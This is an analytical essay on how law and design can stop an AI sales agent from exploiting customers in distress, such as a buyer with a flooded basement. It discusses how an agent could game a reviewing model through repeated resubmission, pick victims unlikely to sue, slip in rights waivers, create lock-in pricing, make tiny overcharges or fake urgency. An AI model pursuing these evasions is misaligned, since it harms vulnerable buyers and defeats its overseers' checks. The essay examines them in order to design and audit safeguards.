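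Finally, the agent has to keep detecting distress to respond to it, so the company will hold information that it could misuse. Under New Jersey's act, a seller that uses personal data for a permitted price difference may not use the data for anything else without the consumer's consent. The pump company could adopt a similar safeguard by using the information that a basement is flooding for delivery but keeping it out of pricing and marketing.

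## How consistently courts and language models apply these standards

Several of the limits discussed so far require judgment, such as whether an alternative was reasonable or a price excessive. A designer could leave those judgments to a language model, either by telling the selling agent not to make unconscionable deals or by having a second model review every quote. This works only if "unconscionable" covers roughly the same deals each time someone applies it. Lawyers have argued since the 1960s about whether it does.

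### Is the word empty?

In a classic critique, *Unconscionability and the Code*, Leff (1967) argued that Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code made nothing clear about the meaning of "unconscionable" except that it was pejorative. He thought a reader couldn't even tell whether the word described how the parties bargained, which he labeled "procedural" unconscionability, or what they agreed to, which he labeled "substantive". The drafters had begun with a more specific version in 1941, which ran to 99 lines and suggested that courts should leave alone any term that both sides had deliberately bargained over. The drafting committee withdrew it, partly because its machinery seemed "too unreckonable", and later drafts became more abstract.

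Leff used the *Williams* furniture case to show what this vagueness allowed. The appeal court sent the case back for a finding on unconscionability without making clear what was wrong with the contract. The problem might have been the clause that let the store take back everything Mrs. Williams had bought. But only one of the 37 jurisdictions with statutes on installment sales banned such clauses, so the clause was hardly extreme by the business standards of the time. Or the problem might have been that the store sold a stereo to a woman it knew was raising seven children on $218 a month. Leff doubted that any legislature would openly forbid selling luxuries to the poor, but he argued that a vague word let judges do so without admitting it, even to themselves.

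Leff also worried about stereotypes. English judges had long protected sailors and young heirs as groups, often without looking closely at the individual bargain, and he wondered how many sailors could still get credit at a reasonable price. A language model told to protect vulnerable people might also judge them by group, treating every elderly caller as helpless and overlooking a confident 40-year-old whose basement is flooding.

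M.P. Ellinghaus replied in 1969 that unconscionability is a standard, not a rule. DiMatteo and Rich (2006) explain in *A Consent Theory of Unconscionability* that Ellinghaus saw it as a residual category for cases that sharper definitions fail to cover, which makes it inherently hard to define. Courts have to work out what it means case by case. Leff partly expected this, predicting that judges would cover the section's defects with "more or less reasonable applications". If judges have done so, a designer could teach an agent from the decisions and largely ignore the statute's wording. Researchers can measure whether the decisions form a pattern.

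### How often claims succeed

Success rates for unconscionability claims vary widely between studies. Becker and Sechrist (2014), in *Claims of Unconscionability*, examined 89 North Carolina cases, and in only three did a court find enough to support a ruling of unconscionability. Randall (2004), in *Judicial Attitudes toward Arbitration and the Resurgence of Unconscionability*, compared cases from across the country in two periods twenty years apart.

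| Study | Cases | Share found unconscionable |
|---|---|---|
| DiMatteo and Rich | 148, from 1968–1980 and 1991–2003 | 37.8% |
| Randall, earlier period | 54, from 1982–1983 | 16.7% |
| Randall, later period | 235, from 2002–2003 | 42.5% |
| Becker and Sechrist | 89, from North Carolina | 3.4% |

A doctrine can be predictable even when claims under it rarely succeed. Someone who guessed that every claim would fail would have been right for 97% of the North Carolina claims but only 62% of DiMatteo and Rich's cases.

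Randall's results are more troubling because they suggest that judges applied unconscionability differently to different kinds of contract. In 2002–2003, courts struck down 50.3% of the challenged arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private arbitrator, but only 25.6% of other challenged contracts. Twenty years earlier the two rates had been about equal, although that comparison rests on just eight arbitration cases. Judges also rejected terms in arbitration agreements, such as confidentiality requirements, that they routinely enforced in other contracts. Federal law forbids courts to single out arbitration agreements in this way. Randall argues that judges who disliked arbitration got around that law by using unconscionability, which is open-ended enough to allow it. Companies had also begun writing harsher arbitration agreements, which may explain some of the increase.

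Landrum (2014), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, checked whether this hostility was widespread, using 460 cases from 20 states between 1980 and 2012. In many of those states, the decisions didn't always support the claim that it was, but Landrum did find "significant variation" in how courts apply the doctrine. McCall (2020), in *Demystifying Unconscionability*, was more optimistic. Based on 463 federal and state cases decided between 2013 and 2017, McCall called the doctrine's application "very predictable" and simpler than the usual two-part test.

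Both could be right, since rulings may follow a pattern within each state that differs from state to state. But scholars disagree even about how consumers fare nationally. Russell, in *Unconscionability's Greatly Exaggerated Death*, reports that courts regularly strike down the interest rates and prices in payday loans, overdraft fees and mortgages. Zipursky and Takhshid, in *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense*, expect consumers to keep losing, because most of the bad deals they complain about are not unjust enough to be unconscionable. An agent that sells pumps nationwide would need to know which courts it should imitate.

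### What predicts a ruling

In 1992, Daniel Ostas tried to predict rulings with an economic model. He claimed that courts tend to strike down terms that allocate costs inefficiently. An example might be a clause that makes the buyer bear the risk of a pump fire that the seller could prevent more cheaply. *Unconscionability and the Contingent Assumptions of Contract Theory* (Browne and Biksacky, 2013) quotes his conclusion that the decisions "mix radical rhetoric with conservative actions". His model would be of limited use for the $1,500 quote, because that price mostly moves money from the buyer to the seller and wastes little if the sale goes ahead.

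DiMatteo and Rich took a broader approach. They searched for decisions that mentioned both unconscionability and Section 2-302, found 187, and dropped those that were duplicates, undecided or only loosely relevant. Two people then read each remaining opinion and recorded whether it mentioned any of 17 features. Several features went with large differences in outcome:

- Claimants who were poor, uneducated or unsophisticated won 22 of 26 cases.
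- Claims involving an excessive price or undue profit succeeded in 17 of 22 cases.
- Consumers won 49% of their cases, and merchants won 16%.
- When the disputed term was conspicuous or the parties had negotiated it, the claim succeeded in 8 of 36 cases.
- None of the eight claimants who had a lawyer when making the contract won.

These figures conflict in the case of the pump. The price is excessive, which suggests a 77% chance of success, but the agent stated it clearly, which suggests 22%. Courts struck down 15 contracts without finding anything unfair about the process, so a clear price wouldn't necessarily protect the seller.

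A regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed, seems to resolve the conflict, but its strongest predictor is nearly the same thing as the verdict. The odds of a ruling of unconscionability were about 94 times higher when a contract was grossly one-sided, a far larger effect than that of any other feature. The readers took this feature from the judge's own opinion, and a judge who has decided to strike down a contract will usually explain that it is one-sided. An agent quoting a price has no judge's opinion to read, so it would have to decide for itself whether $1,500 is grossly one-sided, which is what the designer wanted it to learn from the court decisions.

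A language model trained or tested on published cases has the same problem. A judge writes an opinion after reaching a decision and includes the facts that seemed worth mentioning. A model could predict the outcome accurately from those facts and still do badly with a recording of a phone call, where nobody has picked out the important parts.

### Disputes that leave no record

Published decisions also overrepresent close cases, because parties tend to settle when both sides can predict who would win. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes over pump prices. Any two judges would agree on 900 of them, and the parties settle those. The other 100 go to court, where two judges would agree on only 60. A researcher who studied only the court cases would find 60% agreement, although the judges would have agreed on 96% of all the disputes.

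The claims that reach court aren't always close. Only three of the 89 in North Carolina succeeded, and more probably would have if most had been close. Someone already being sued for a debt may add unconscionability as a defense because doing so takes little extra effort. Many decisions also go unpublished. According to DiMatteo and Rich, the database they searched held an estimated 38% of federal appeal decisions and 10–15% of federal trial court decisions. Most bargains never lead to a dispute, including those of buyers with flooded basements who pay $1,500 and are too busy dealing with the flood to sue.

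A buyer who did sue would probably end up in a local court. In *Contract Law and Civil Justice in Local Courts*, Hwang and Weinstein-Tull (2026) estimate that such courts hear more than 80% of American contract disputes. These courts rarely issue written opinions, and many states let people without law degrees serve as judges in them. Hwang and Weinstein-Tull interviewed 25 local judges in Arizona, where these courts can hear civil claims of up to $10,000, and Pennsylvania, where the limit is $12,000. Eighteen of the judges had no law degree, and five didn't know what unconscionability was.

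The other 20 described it very differently. Some thought a contract had to shock the conscience, while others would ask only whether it was quite unreasonable or lacked common sense. One cited a woman paying $20,000 for a car worth $3,000, and another a $500 late fee on rent of $1,000. A third applied the word to a landscaper who had used a subcontractor without telling the customer. One judge was reluctant to use the doctrine at all, explaining that "a deal is a deal".

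These were interviews, so they don't show how often the judges would disagree about the same contract. Hwang and Weinstein-Tull also found that local judges often care about the fairness the doctrine is meant to protect, even when they don't know its details. Some persuade the winning side to compromise, which wouldn't show up in a count of rulings. But the interviews suggest that the pump buyer's chances would depend a good deal on which judge heard the case. They also suggest that language models have learned about unconscionability mainly from the courts least likely to hear a case like this.

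### A language model as the judge

One experiment compared a language model with real judges on a task where sympathy might matter, although it didn't involve a contract. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how consistent the ruling under appeal was with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges and precedent had little effect on them, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o. Prompts designed to make GPT-4o behave more like a human judge made little difference. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for current ones.

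Some sympathetic facts are legally relevant in unconscionability cases, so ignoring sympathy is not always an advantage. The judge in *Jones*, the freezer case, counted the buyers' poverty in their favor. A good judge of pump sales should consider the rising water and the lack of another seller, but not the caller's charm or whether the report of the call describes the seller as "offering" the pump for $1,500 or "demanding" $1,500 for it. A designer can check this with pairs of test cases that differ in only one irrelevant detail.

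Disagreement among human judges limits how closely any model can match them. Suppose two judges agree on 80% of a set of deals. A model can match both judges on those deals but only one on each of the rest, so its average agreement with them can't exceed 90%. If a developer reports 95% accuracy on an open standard, the designer should ask whose answers counted as correct and whether the test left out the deals that people disagreed about.

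A single model can apply the same approach to every deal, which is a clear advantage over a group of local judges, but it can also repeat the same mistake in every deal. If one judge in five wrongly accepts the sale of pumps at $1,500, most buyers who sue will still get help, but none will if the only model reviewing a company's sales makes that mistake.

### A million deals

Even a very accurate model makes many mistakes when exploitation is rare. Suppose an agent makes a million deals, 1% of them exploitative, and a model reviews each one, correctly classifying 95% of the exploitative deals and 95% of the harmless ones.

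| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 exploitative deals | 9,500 | 500 |
| 990,000 harmless deals | 49,500 | 940,500 |

The model catches nearly all the exploitation, but about 84% of the deals it flags are harmless. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about 1% of harmless deals instead of 5%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, because a model that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, compared with 95% for this model, but would miss all the exploitation.

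A second model could check the flagged deals. If it were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag 9,025 exploitative deals and only 2,475 harmless ones. But two models trained on similar material are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. The figures also assume that the agent isn't searching for deals that its judge will wrongly accept.

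### A rule first, then a judge

A fixed rule makes mistakes too, but people can find them before the first sale, whereas they can't list in advance the harmless deals that a language model will flag. For example, they can work out that a limit of the ordinary price plus documented costs would treat a rich pond enthusiast who gladly pays $1,500 as a victim. Leff's advice also favors rules, since he wanted lawmakers to forbid a practice openly and understand what they were forbidding.

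Russell Korobkin, whom DiMatteo and Rich quote, suggests that legislatures are better placed to regulate a term with a fixed rule when its costs and benefits are similar in most contracts, and that courts are better placed when those costs and benefits depend heavily on the circumstances. Pump prices mostly suit a fixed rule, because the company knows what it normally charges and what a night delivery costs. One-of-a-kind goods and complicated contract terms are better suited to the courts. Beh (2015), in *Curing the Infirmities*, adds that unconscionability rarely changes how large, experienced companies bargain, and that statutes work better against practices common to a whole industry. An agent that makes a million deals resembles a large, experienced company more than a one-time seller.

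The designer can use the rule to decide which deals the model reviews. Suppose 50,000 of the million deals exceed the price limit, including 9,800 of the 10,000 exploitative ones, and the 95% model reviews only those 50,000. It catches 9,310 exploitative deals and wrongly flags 2,010 harmless ones. Compared with reviewing everything, it misses 190 more exploitative deals but wrongly flags 47,490 fewer harmless ones. Results would probably be somewhat worse in practice, because a harmless deal with a high price is harder to tell from exploitation than an ordinary sale.

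The harm from the remaining mistakes depends on what the agent does with a flagged deal. If it refuses to sell, a false alarm could leave someone without a pump. If it instead lowers the price to the ordinary price plus documented costs, the seller loses some profit in a false alarm, but the buyer still gets the pump.

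## Writing the prohibition into the agent's objective

Once a company has chosen a price limit and decided which deals a model should review, it still has to build both into an agent whose job is to make money. It can do this in several ways, and the same limit can produce different behavior depending on the method.

### Four encodings

Let *x* be an offer the pump seller could make, *C*(*x*) the total the buyer would pay under it, and *L* the highest total the company permits. Profit here means average profit, given the agent's estimate of the probability of a flood. *J*(*x*) is a second model's estimate of the probability that the offer is exploitative, and that model blocks the offer if *J*(*x*) reaches *t*.

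| Encoding | Formula or wording | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Maximize profit(*x*) over offers where *C*(*x*) ≤ *L* | A filter on the agent's quotes |
| Penalty | Maximize profit(*x*) − *λ* × (any amount by which *C*(*x*) exceeds *L*) | The reward used in training |
| Veto | Maximize profit(*x*) over offers where *J*(*x*) < *t* | A second model that reviews quotes |
| Instruction | "Sell for as much as you can, but don't take unfair advantage of anyone who urgently needs a pump and can't reasonably get one elsewhere." | The agent's prompt |

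Kolt and colleagues point out that these places differ in how quickly and cheaply a developer can change them. California's new rules on passing on costs should take effect on January 1, 2027. A company can edit a filter or a prompt that day, but an agent that learned the old limit in training may need retraining.

The price limit is a constraint, so the agent can't trade it off against anything. However sure it is that a basement is flooding, it can't quote more than *L*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, similarly describes the few absolute prohibitions on those models as filters on the acceptable actions. A price limit's weakness is that it controls only what *C* counts.

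Under a penalty, the agent still overcharges when the extra profit exceeds the deduction. Suppose the limit is $450 and the agent quotes $1,500 to a buyer it knows is flooded, which is $1,050 over. If *λ*, the penalty per dollar over the limit, is 0.5, the agent scores $1,200 in profit minus a $525 penalty, or $675. Quoting $450 would score only $150, so it overcharges. If *λ* is above 1, each dollar over the limit lowers the score by more than it adds in profit, and $450 becomes the better quote. But another reward can still outweigh the penalty. If the agent also gets a bonus worth $2,000 for reaching a monthly revenue target, overpricing a single pump can raise its score when that sale takes it past the target.

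An agent subject to a veto can search for the reviewing model's mistakes. Suppose the reviewing model wrongly approves 2% of the ways of presenting a $1,500 sale. If its errors are independent, an agent that can submit 100 versions has about an 87% chance of getting at least one approved. The company can prevent this by allowing one submission per caller and replacing a blocked price with *L*. But over thousands of sales, an agent that keeps learning may still work out which presentations pass.

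The written instruction is the only one of the four that covers tricks nobody listed. But it leaves the hardest decision, what counts as unfair, to a model instructed in the same sentence to sell for as much as it can.

### A penalty equal to expected damages

A penalty set at what overcharging would cost the company in court is far too low when few victims sue.

Suppose 2 in 100 overcharged buyers sue and win, and each gets back the $1,050 overcharge. Expected damages are then $21 per overcharged sale. An agent that subtracts them from profit scores $1,179 for a $1,500 sale and $150 for a $450 one. On 100 overcharged sales to flood victims, the company makes $120,000, refunds $2,100 and keeps $117,900. Lawsuits alone would make overcharging less profitable than selling at $450 only if each successful buyer recovered more than $52,500, which is 50 times the loss.

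Moderately higher damages can make the agent choose its victims more carefully. Suppose courts tripled the refund to $3,150. A lawyer with a flooded basement might have a 40% chance of suing and winning, which would cost the agent $1,260 on average, more than the $1,200 it would make. A tenant who works nights and speaks little English might have a 1% chance, which would cost the agent $31.50 on average. The agent would therefore charge the lawyer $450 and the tenant $1,500.

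*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of agent an "AI henchman". It is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever it expects doing so to be advantageous. A henchman has most reason to avoid violations that are easy to detect and trace, and the paper compares it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the traffic laws.

The designer doesn't need to discount the penalty by the chance that a victim sues, which has no bearing on how badly the agent treated the buyer. About 2% of the overcharges in this example reach court, but the company's own records show all of them. A penalty somewhat larger than the full $1,050 on every such sale removes the profit that remains when lawsuits are rare.

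### The pump under three limits

The size of *L* affects both the final price and how sure the agent must be of a caller's distress before it gambles on it. In the table, the pump costs $300, the agent is 90% sure of a flood, and any limit applies as a hard constraint.

| Limit | Quote | Average profit at 90% | Belief above which this quote beats $450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $1,080 | 12.5% |
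| Doubling test | $900 | $540 | 25% |
| 10% cap | $495 | $175.50 | About 77% |

The last column is the $150 profit on an ordinary sale divided by the profit at the higher quote. For the cap, that is $150 ÷ $195.

Suppose the agent is only 50% sure that the buyer is flooded. It quotes $1,500 with no limit, $900 under the doubling test, and $450 under the cap. The cap produces the lowest quote because an extra $45 from a flooded buyer isn't worth the risk of losing a pond owner. At this level of certainty, the cap saves the flooded buyer the whole markup and lets the pond owner buy a pump too.

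When the agent is 90% sure that a caller has no pond, it quotes $495, and the one caller in ten who does have a pond goes without. The company gains an average of $25.50 per call from this. Either setting *L* at the ordinary price of $450 or applying the rule that a buyer's distress must not change the terms would remove that last reason to guess.

Under the doubling test, a shop's new agent could charge flooded customers $900 and still fully comply with its instructions, even if the shop had always charged everyone $450.

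### When a cap stops the sale

Now suppose the roads are flooded and getting a pump to the buyer tonight costs $250. The total cost is $550, so a sale at the $495 cap loses $55. The agent scores zero for refusing, so it refuses. It could instead offer delivery on Thursday for $495 and make its $195, while the buyer's basement fills up.

The buyer would gladly have paid $1,500 and now has no pump. This seems to support the nonworseness argument against price limits, but a cost exception solves the problem without abolishing the cap. If the company adds the $250 to the limit, the agent can quote $745. It makes $195 again, and the buyer pays about half of what the agent would have charged with no limit. The doubling test doesn't need an exception here, because a $900 sale still makes $350.

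A ban on turning away distressed callers can't replace the exception, because the ban alone would make the company lose $55 on every night delivery, and the company would probably stop delivering at night. The two rules work better together, since the exception makes the sale worthwhile and the ban stops the agent from dropping callers who are profitable, but less so than they could have been.

The exception needs limits. An agent could hire a delivery firm that the pump company owns and pay it $600 for a $250 trip. The agent should count only what the company pays to outsiders, or what the same trip would normally cost in that weather. It should also pass costs on without a percentage markup, because if it may add 10% to every delivery bill, it earns more by choosing a more expensive driver.

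### Ways around the limit

An agent that can't raise the price will look for profit in whatever the limit doesn't cover. *C* already counts any extra fees, so the agent may take away the buyer's rights instead.

Suppose 8% of pumps fail on the first night, and a refund costs the shop $450. A clause waiving refunds saves the shop an average of $36 per sale. If each failure also causes $1,500 of damage that the shop would be liable for, a clause waiving that liability saves another $120. The agent could present both clauses as standard terms, and a caller standing in water is unlikely to argue. Putting a dollar value on every possible clause is hard, so it's simpler to let the agent choose from a short list of contracts that a person has approved and give it no power to write new terms.

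An agent can also make money by creating dependence before the emergency. It might sell a pump for $200, at a $100 loss. The pump works only with the shop's own filters, which cost the shop $5 each. The agent lists them at $400 through the dry months, when nobody needs one, and still charges $400 on the night of the flood. A 10% cap on price increases permits this because the price hasn't risen. The shop has made $295 from the customer instead of $150.

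Checking each sale separately would miss this, so the company could instead apply the limit to everything a customer pays over the life of the pump. It could also rerun the agent's plan without the expensive filter, as in the test for contrived threats. Many honest businesses sell a machine cheaply and make their profit on supplies, so a suspicious result should lead to a human review, not an automatic ban.

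The law is perhaps weakest against very small overcharges. An agent that sells late-night pharmacy deliveries might add $2 whenever a customer sounds ill. Over five million such orders, it would collect $10 million, about as much as it would by overcharging 9,500 flooded homeowners by $1,050 each. No judge would find $2 unconscionable, and hardly anyone would sue to get it back. A model that reviews one order at a time would approve every one. To prevent this, the company has to limit both the amount the agent earns from each customer's distress and the total it earns from distress across all customers.

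### Gaps in the instructions

Nobody can list every evasion in advance. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in a 2018 paper that designers of AI systems share this problem with people who write contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, and so are reward functions. In one of their examples, a robot earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function has no penalty for doing so, whereas a human worker with an equally incomplete contract would walk around it.

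People can work under incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI systems that could do the same. For the pump seller, the gap is in the instruction to sell for as much as possible. A human clerk given that instruction by the owner would probably understand that it didn't include taking $1,500 from a neighbor in trouble.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, also fills gaps, but mostly in favor of the principal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that an agent has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. For example, an agent who must send a document overnight may choose the courier. A duty of loyalty fills the remaining gaps by requiring the agent to act only for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai criticize computer science for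 neglecting the third parties who deal with an agent, though their own proposals for third parties mainly concern disclosing whom the agent represents. An agent that fills every gap by asking what the shop's owner wants may well conclude that the owner wants $1,500. Riedl and Desai do set a limit, which is that the principal's authority "never supersedes the law".

Work on incomplete contracts suggests weakening the incentive instead. When an employer pays heavily for what it can measure, workers neglect the rest. The pump company could score its agent on completed sales at the list price rather than on profit, so the agent would have no reason to invent a handling fee. The company would give up some legitimate profit, such as the extra a rich pond enthusiast might have paid, but would have far fewer evasions to search for.

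### Why take the limits from law

Older proposals for law-following machines assumed programmers would have to translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made that assumption obsolete. Models can already read statutes and cases with some reliability, and future agents should be able to find the relevant law, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer about hard cases. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey them, even when a principal would profit from a violation.

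Law is also more detailed than most principles written by developers. Kolt and colleagues contrast it with an instruction such as "uphold fairness", which comes with only a few short scenarios. An agent deciding what is fair to a buyer hit by a flood could consult court cases about freezers, gear parts and tugboats, in which real people argued both sides. Legal rules also vary with a person's role, so an agent that shops for consumers and one that buys for a large company could follow different rules, as their human counterparts do.

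However, an agent that merely obeys the law could still quote $1,500 for the pump. Unconscionability and duress give the buyer a way out of a contract, and only price-gouging law sets out beforehand what an American seller must not do. A designer who wants to use the other two doctrines has to turn a remedy into a duty, for example by instructing the agent never to offer terms that a court would probably refuse to enforce.

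That goes beyond what O'Keefe and colleagues defend. They are most confident about their requirement for basic criminal, constitutional and tort law, and for agents that exercise government power. They are unsure whether it is justified elsewhere, and they would let an agent take some legal risk. A private sale of a pump is far from their central cases.

### Stricter than a court

A court's limits may be too lenient for an agent, even as a minimum, because some of them reflect what courts can find out. A judge who hears the case years later can't easily tell a desperate buyer from one who regrets a purchase, so it makes sense for the judge to step in only when the price is nearly double the market value or the seller's bad attitude is obvious. The pump seller knows its costs, its estimate of the chance of a flood and what it would have charged on a dry day, so it has much less need for a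 margin of error.

A designer can sort the limits by asking whether a court would keep them if it had the agent's records. The court would probably drop the doubling threshold, because it is a proxy for facts already in the records. It would probably keep the requirement that the buyer lacked a reasonable alternative, because that is part of what makes the conduct wrong. The concern that broad rules encourage sellers to refuse to deal would probably remain too, since it applies to software as much as to landlords.

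Imperfect enforcement can also make a law too strict for an agent. Kolt and colleagues note that lawmakers expect only partial enforcement, and that perfect compliance can be harmful, as when a self-driving car keeps to the speed limit on the way to the hospital. Similarly, if the 10% cap's cost exception doesn't clearly cover a $250 delivery, a human shopkeeper might charge $700 anyway, and few prosecutors would object. An agent that never takes a legal risk would let the basement flood. So a designer who copies the law exactly may get an agent that is too lenient about unconscionability and too rigid about price caps.

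The main objection to going beyond the law is that it costs the principal money. A strict seller that sells pumps to ten flooded callers a month at $450 each makes a profit of $1,500. A rival that charges them $1,500 each makes $12,000 and can spend the difference on stock and advertising. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for AI henchmen to develop by default. Being strict costs less when both sellers have pumps, since callers will choose the cheaper one, but exploitation is most profitable when only one seller has them.

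It also matters who sets the limit. If the pump company restricts its own agent, it gives up its own profit, and nobody else has much reason to complain. If a developer builds the same limit into a model that thousands of sellers use, it imposes something like a national price control that no legislature voted for. The argument that public law is more legitimate than company policy then counts against the developer. One compromise is for developers to make the stricter limit a default that businesses can relax as far as the law allows. But the businesses most eager to exploit people would relax it, and only legislation can bind them.

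### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

The two companies' published rules for their models deal with honesty and harm in detail but don't appear to limit prices. Anthropic's constitution calls the businesses that build on Claude operators and the people who talk to their products users, and Claude treats both as principals. A homeowner with a flooded house who calls a pump shop's Claude-based agent would normally be a user, whose wellbeing Claude should consider. If the homeowner's own AI agent makes the call, the homeowner may be only a third party. Claude should still give weight to a third party's interests, but the constitution's guidance for a negotiation is to be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests.

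Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. The constitution has no comparable rule for bargains. Its rule against manipulation prohibits persuasion that exploits "psychological weaknesses or biases" but allows accurate and relevant appeals to self-interest. Claude therefore couldn't invent a second buyer to hurry the caller, but it could truthfully warn that the water will reach the furnace by midnight and then quote $1,500. Claude should weigh vulnerability, among other factors such as severity and consent, when judging a possible harm, but none of the hard constraints concerns exploitation.

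This fits Anthropic's general preference for judgment over rules. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that bright lines make a model more predictable and testable but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Askell and Carlsmith think firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a commitment would encourage manipulation. A selling agent under constant pressure to raise profits seems to meet the second condition, which is a reason for the pump company to add its own price limit.

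OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Another value, care, includes considering the situation of anyone a model's work affects, respecting social and professional norms, and producing dependable results, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A flooded homeowner is affected, and many people would say that charging $1,500 breaches social norms, but a model would have to draw that conclusion itself.

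The model also has less freedom to act on such a conclusion. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow a chain of command that runs from OpenAI through developers to users. If a pump shop tells its agent to charge $1,500 in a place with no declared emergency, the agent should probably comply unless a higher rule forbids it.

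In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found some changes that bear on evasion. OpenAI expanded its discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also added that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, which would rule out having a delivery firm's agent collect the forbidden markup. But OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects to a level that users can override, which could matter when an agent told to restock buys up a town's last pumps.

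Models don't always follow these documents. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of its tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Those are older models, and the tests ranged from tone to safety, so the figures don't show how often a current model would obey a one-sentence prohibition on taking unfair advantage while selling a pump.

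## Testing an agent for exploitation, and what tests have found

A pump company can run its own paired tests to see how its agent treats a caller in trouble, rather than guess from general scores.

### Staging the calls

A paired test of the pump seller could go like this:

1. Write several dozen scripts in which a caller asks for a pump tonight. Make two versions of each, identical except that one caller has a garden pond and the other has a flooding basement.
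2. Give every call to a fresh copy of the agent, in random order, so that no copy hears both versions and any change in stock or wholesale prices affects both groups alike.
3. Record the first quote, the final price, the delivery time, the warranty, any extras, and whether the agent refused to sell.
4. Repeat the test with proxies. Neither caller mentions a flood, but one calls in heavy rain and speaks in short, hurried sentences.
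5. Repeat it with the caller mentioning the flood at different moments: immediately, only when the agent asks, and after the agent has already quoted $450.

The last step detects an agent that withdraws its $450 quote once it hears about the water. Both callers always want delivery tonight, so the driver's cost can't explain a difference in price.

The auditor should compare offers, not just completed sales. An agent that hung up on half of the flooded callers and sold to the rest at $450 would look perfect in the sales records. Keeping the caller's behavior the same across calls also helps. A language model playing the homeowner may bargain less hard when its role includes a flood, which would raise the price even if the seller treats everyone alike. Using a fixed script or comparing only first quotes avoids this problem.

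The company can test whether a written prohibition works by running the whole test with and without it in the prompt. TechRepublic describes a Manager Coercion Benchmark in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation across the models tested. A prohibition on unfair prices may work less well, because coercion is probably easier for a model to recognize than an unfair price.

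### How many calls it takes

Prices can vary from call to call even when the flood makes no difference, so the auditor needs enough calls to tell a real gap from chance. The number for each version is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ* ÷ *δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the prices and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power). If prices vary by 20% and the auditor wants to detect a 5% difference, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 16, or about 250 calls with a flood and 250 without. On a $450 pump, a 5% overcharge is $22.50.

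Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many calls, about 1,000 per version. Close matching reduces the number. If prices for the two versions of a script have a correlation of 0.75, about 63 pairs are enough to detect the larger difference. Detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 7% takes about 270 calls per version. An auditor who compares ten unrelated terms has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so it's best to choose the main comparison beforehand.

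An auditor can detect an agent that routinely quotes flood victims $1,500 with fewer than 250 calls. Larger samples are needed to detect small overcharges, such as the extra $2 on a late-night pharmacy order, and large overcharges that are rare. Suppose the agent quotes $1,500 to one flooded caller in 200 and $450 to everyone else. The average quote to flooded callers rises by only $5.25, or about 1%, and 250 calls would be unlikely to reveal that difference. There is also a 29% chance that none of the 250 flooded test callers gets the high quote. The auditor needs about 600 such calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and should check the most expensive quotes individually as well as the average.

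### Pleading and needing

Sounding desperate can get a negotiator a better deal. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Federico Bianchi and colleagues had language models bargain in several games, including one about buying and selling. A model that pretended to be desperate could improve its payoff by 20% against a standard GPT-4. GPT-4 seems to have made concessions to a counterparty that begged, which is the opposite of exploiting it. But the begging model was only pretending, and it stood to lose no more than usual if the deal fell through. The model being tested, GPT-4, is also several generations old.

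A caller with a flooding basement may plead, and may also raise their reservation price by revealing the flood. The pleading might lower the agent's quote while the flood raises it, so a test that always combines them could find no difference. The auditor can separate them with four versions of the caller: a calm pond owner, a pleading pond owner, a calm flood victim and a pleading flood victim. The total stays at 500 calls, because 125 of each version gives 250 calls with a flood and 250 without, and 250 with pleading and 250 without.

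Optimization can also teach an agent which emotions to display. EvoEmo, a method that Yunbo Long and colleagues published in 2025, evolves policies for showing emotion during a negotiation, keeping those that get the best results. Buyers using the evolved policies saved more than buyers with no such policy or a single fixed emotion. A policy can score well whether or not the emotion is genuine, so similar training could teach a pump seller to create false urgency by inventing a second buyer. If the seller told pond owners the same lie, a paired test would find no difference. The auditor therefore has to check both the agent's prices and whether its statements are true.

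### A simulated year of business

An agent may need months to make a customer dependent on it, and a staged call lasts only minutes. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Andon Labs tells the model in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and, in a line quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, that it is "expected to do what it takes to maximize profits".

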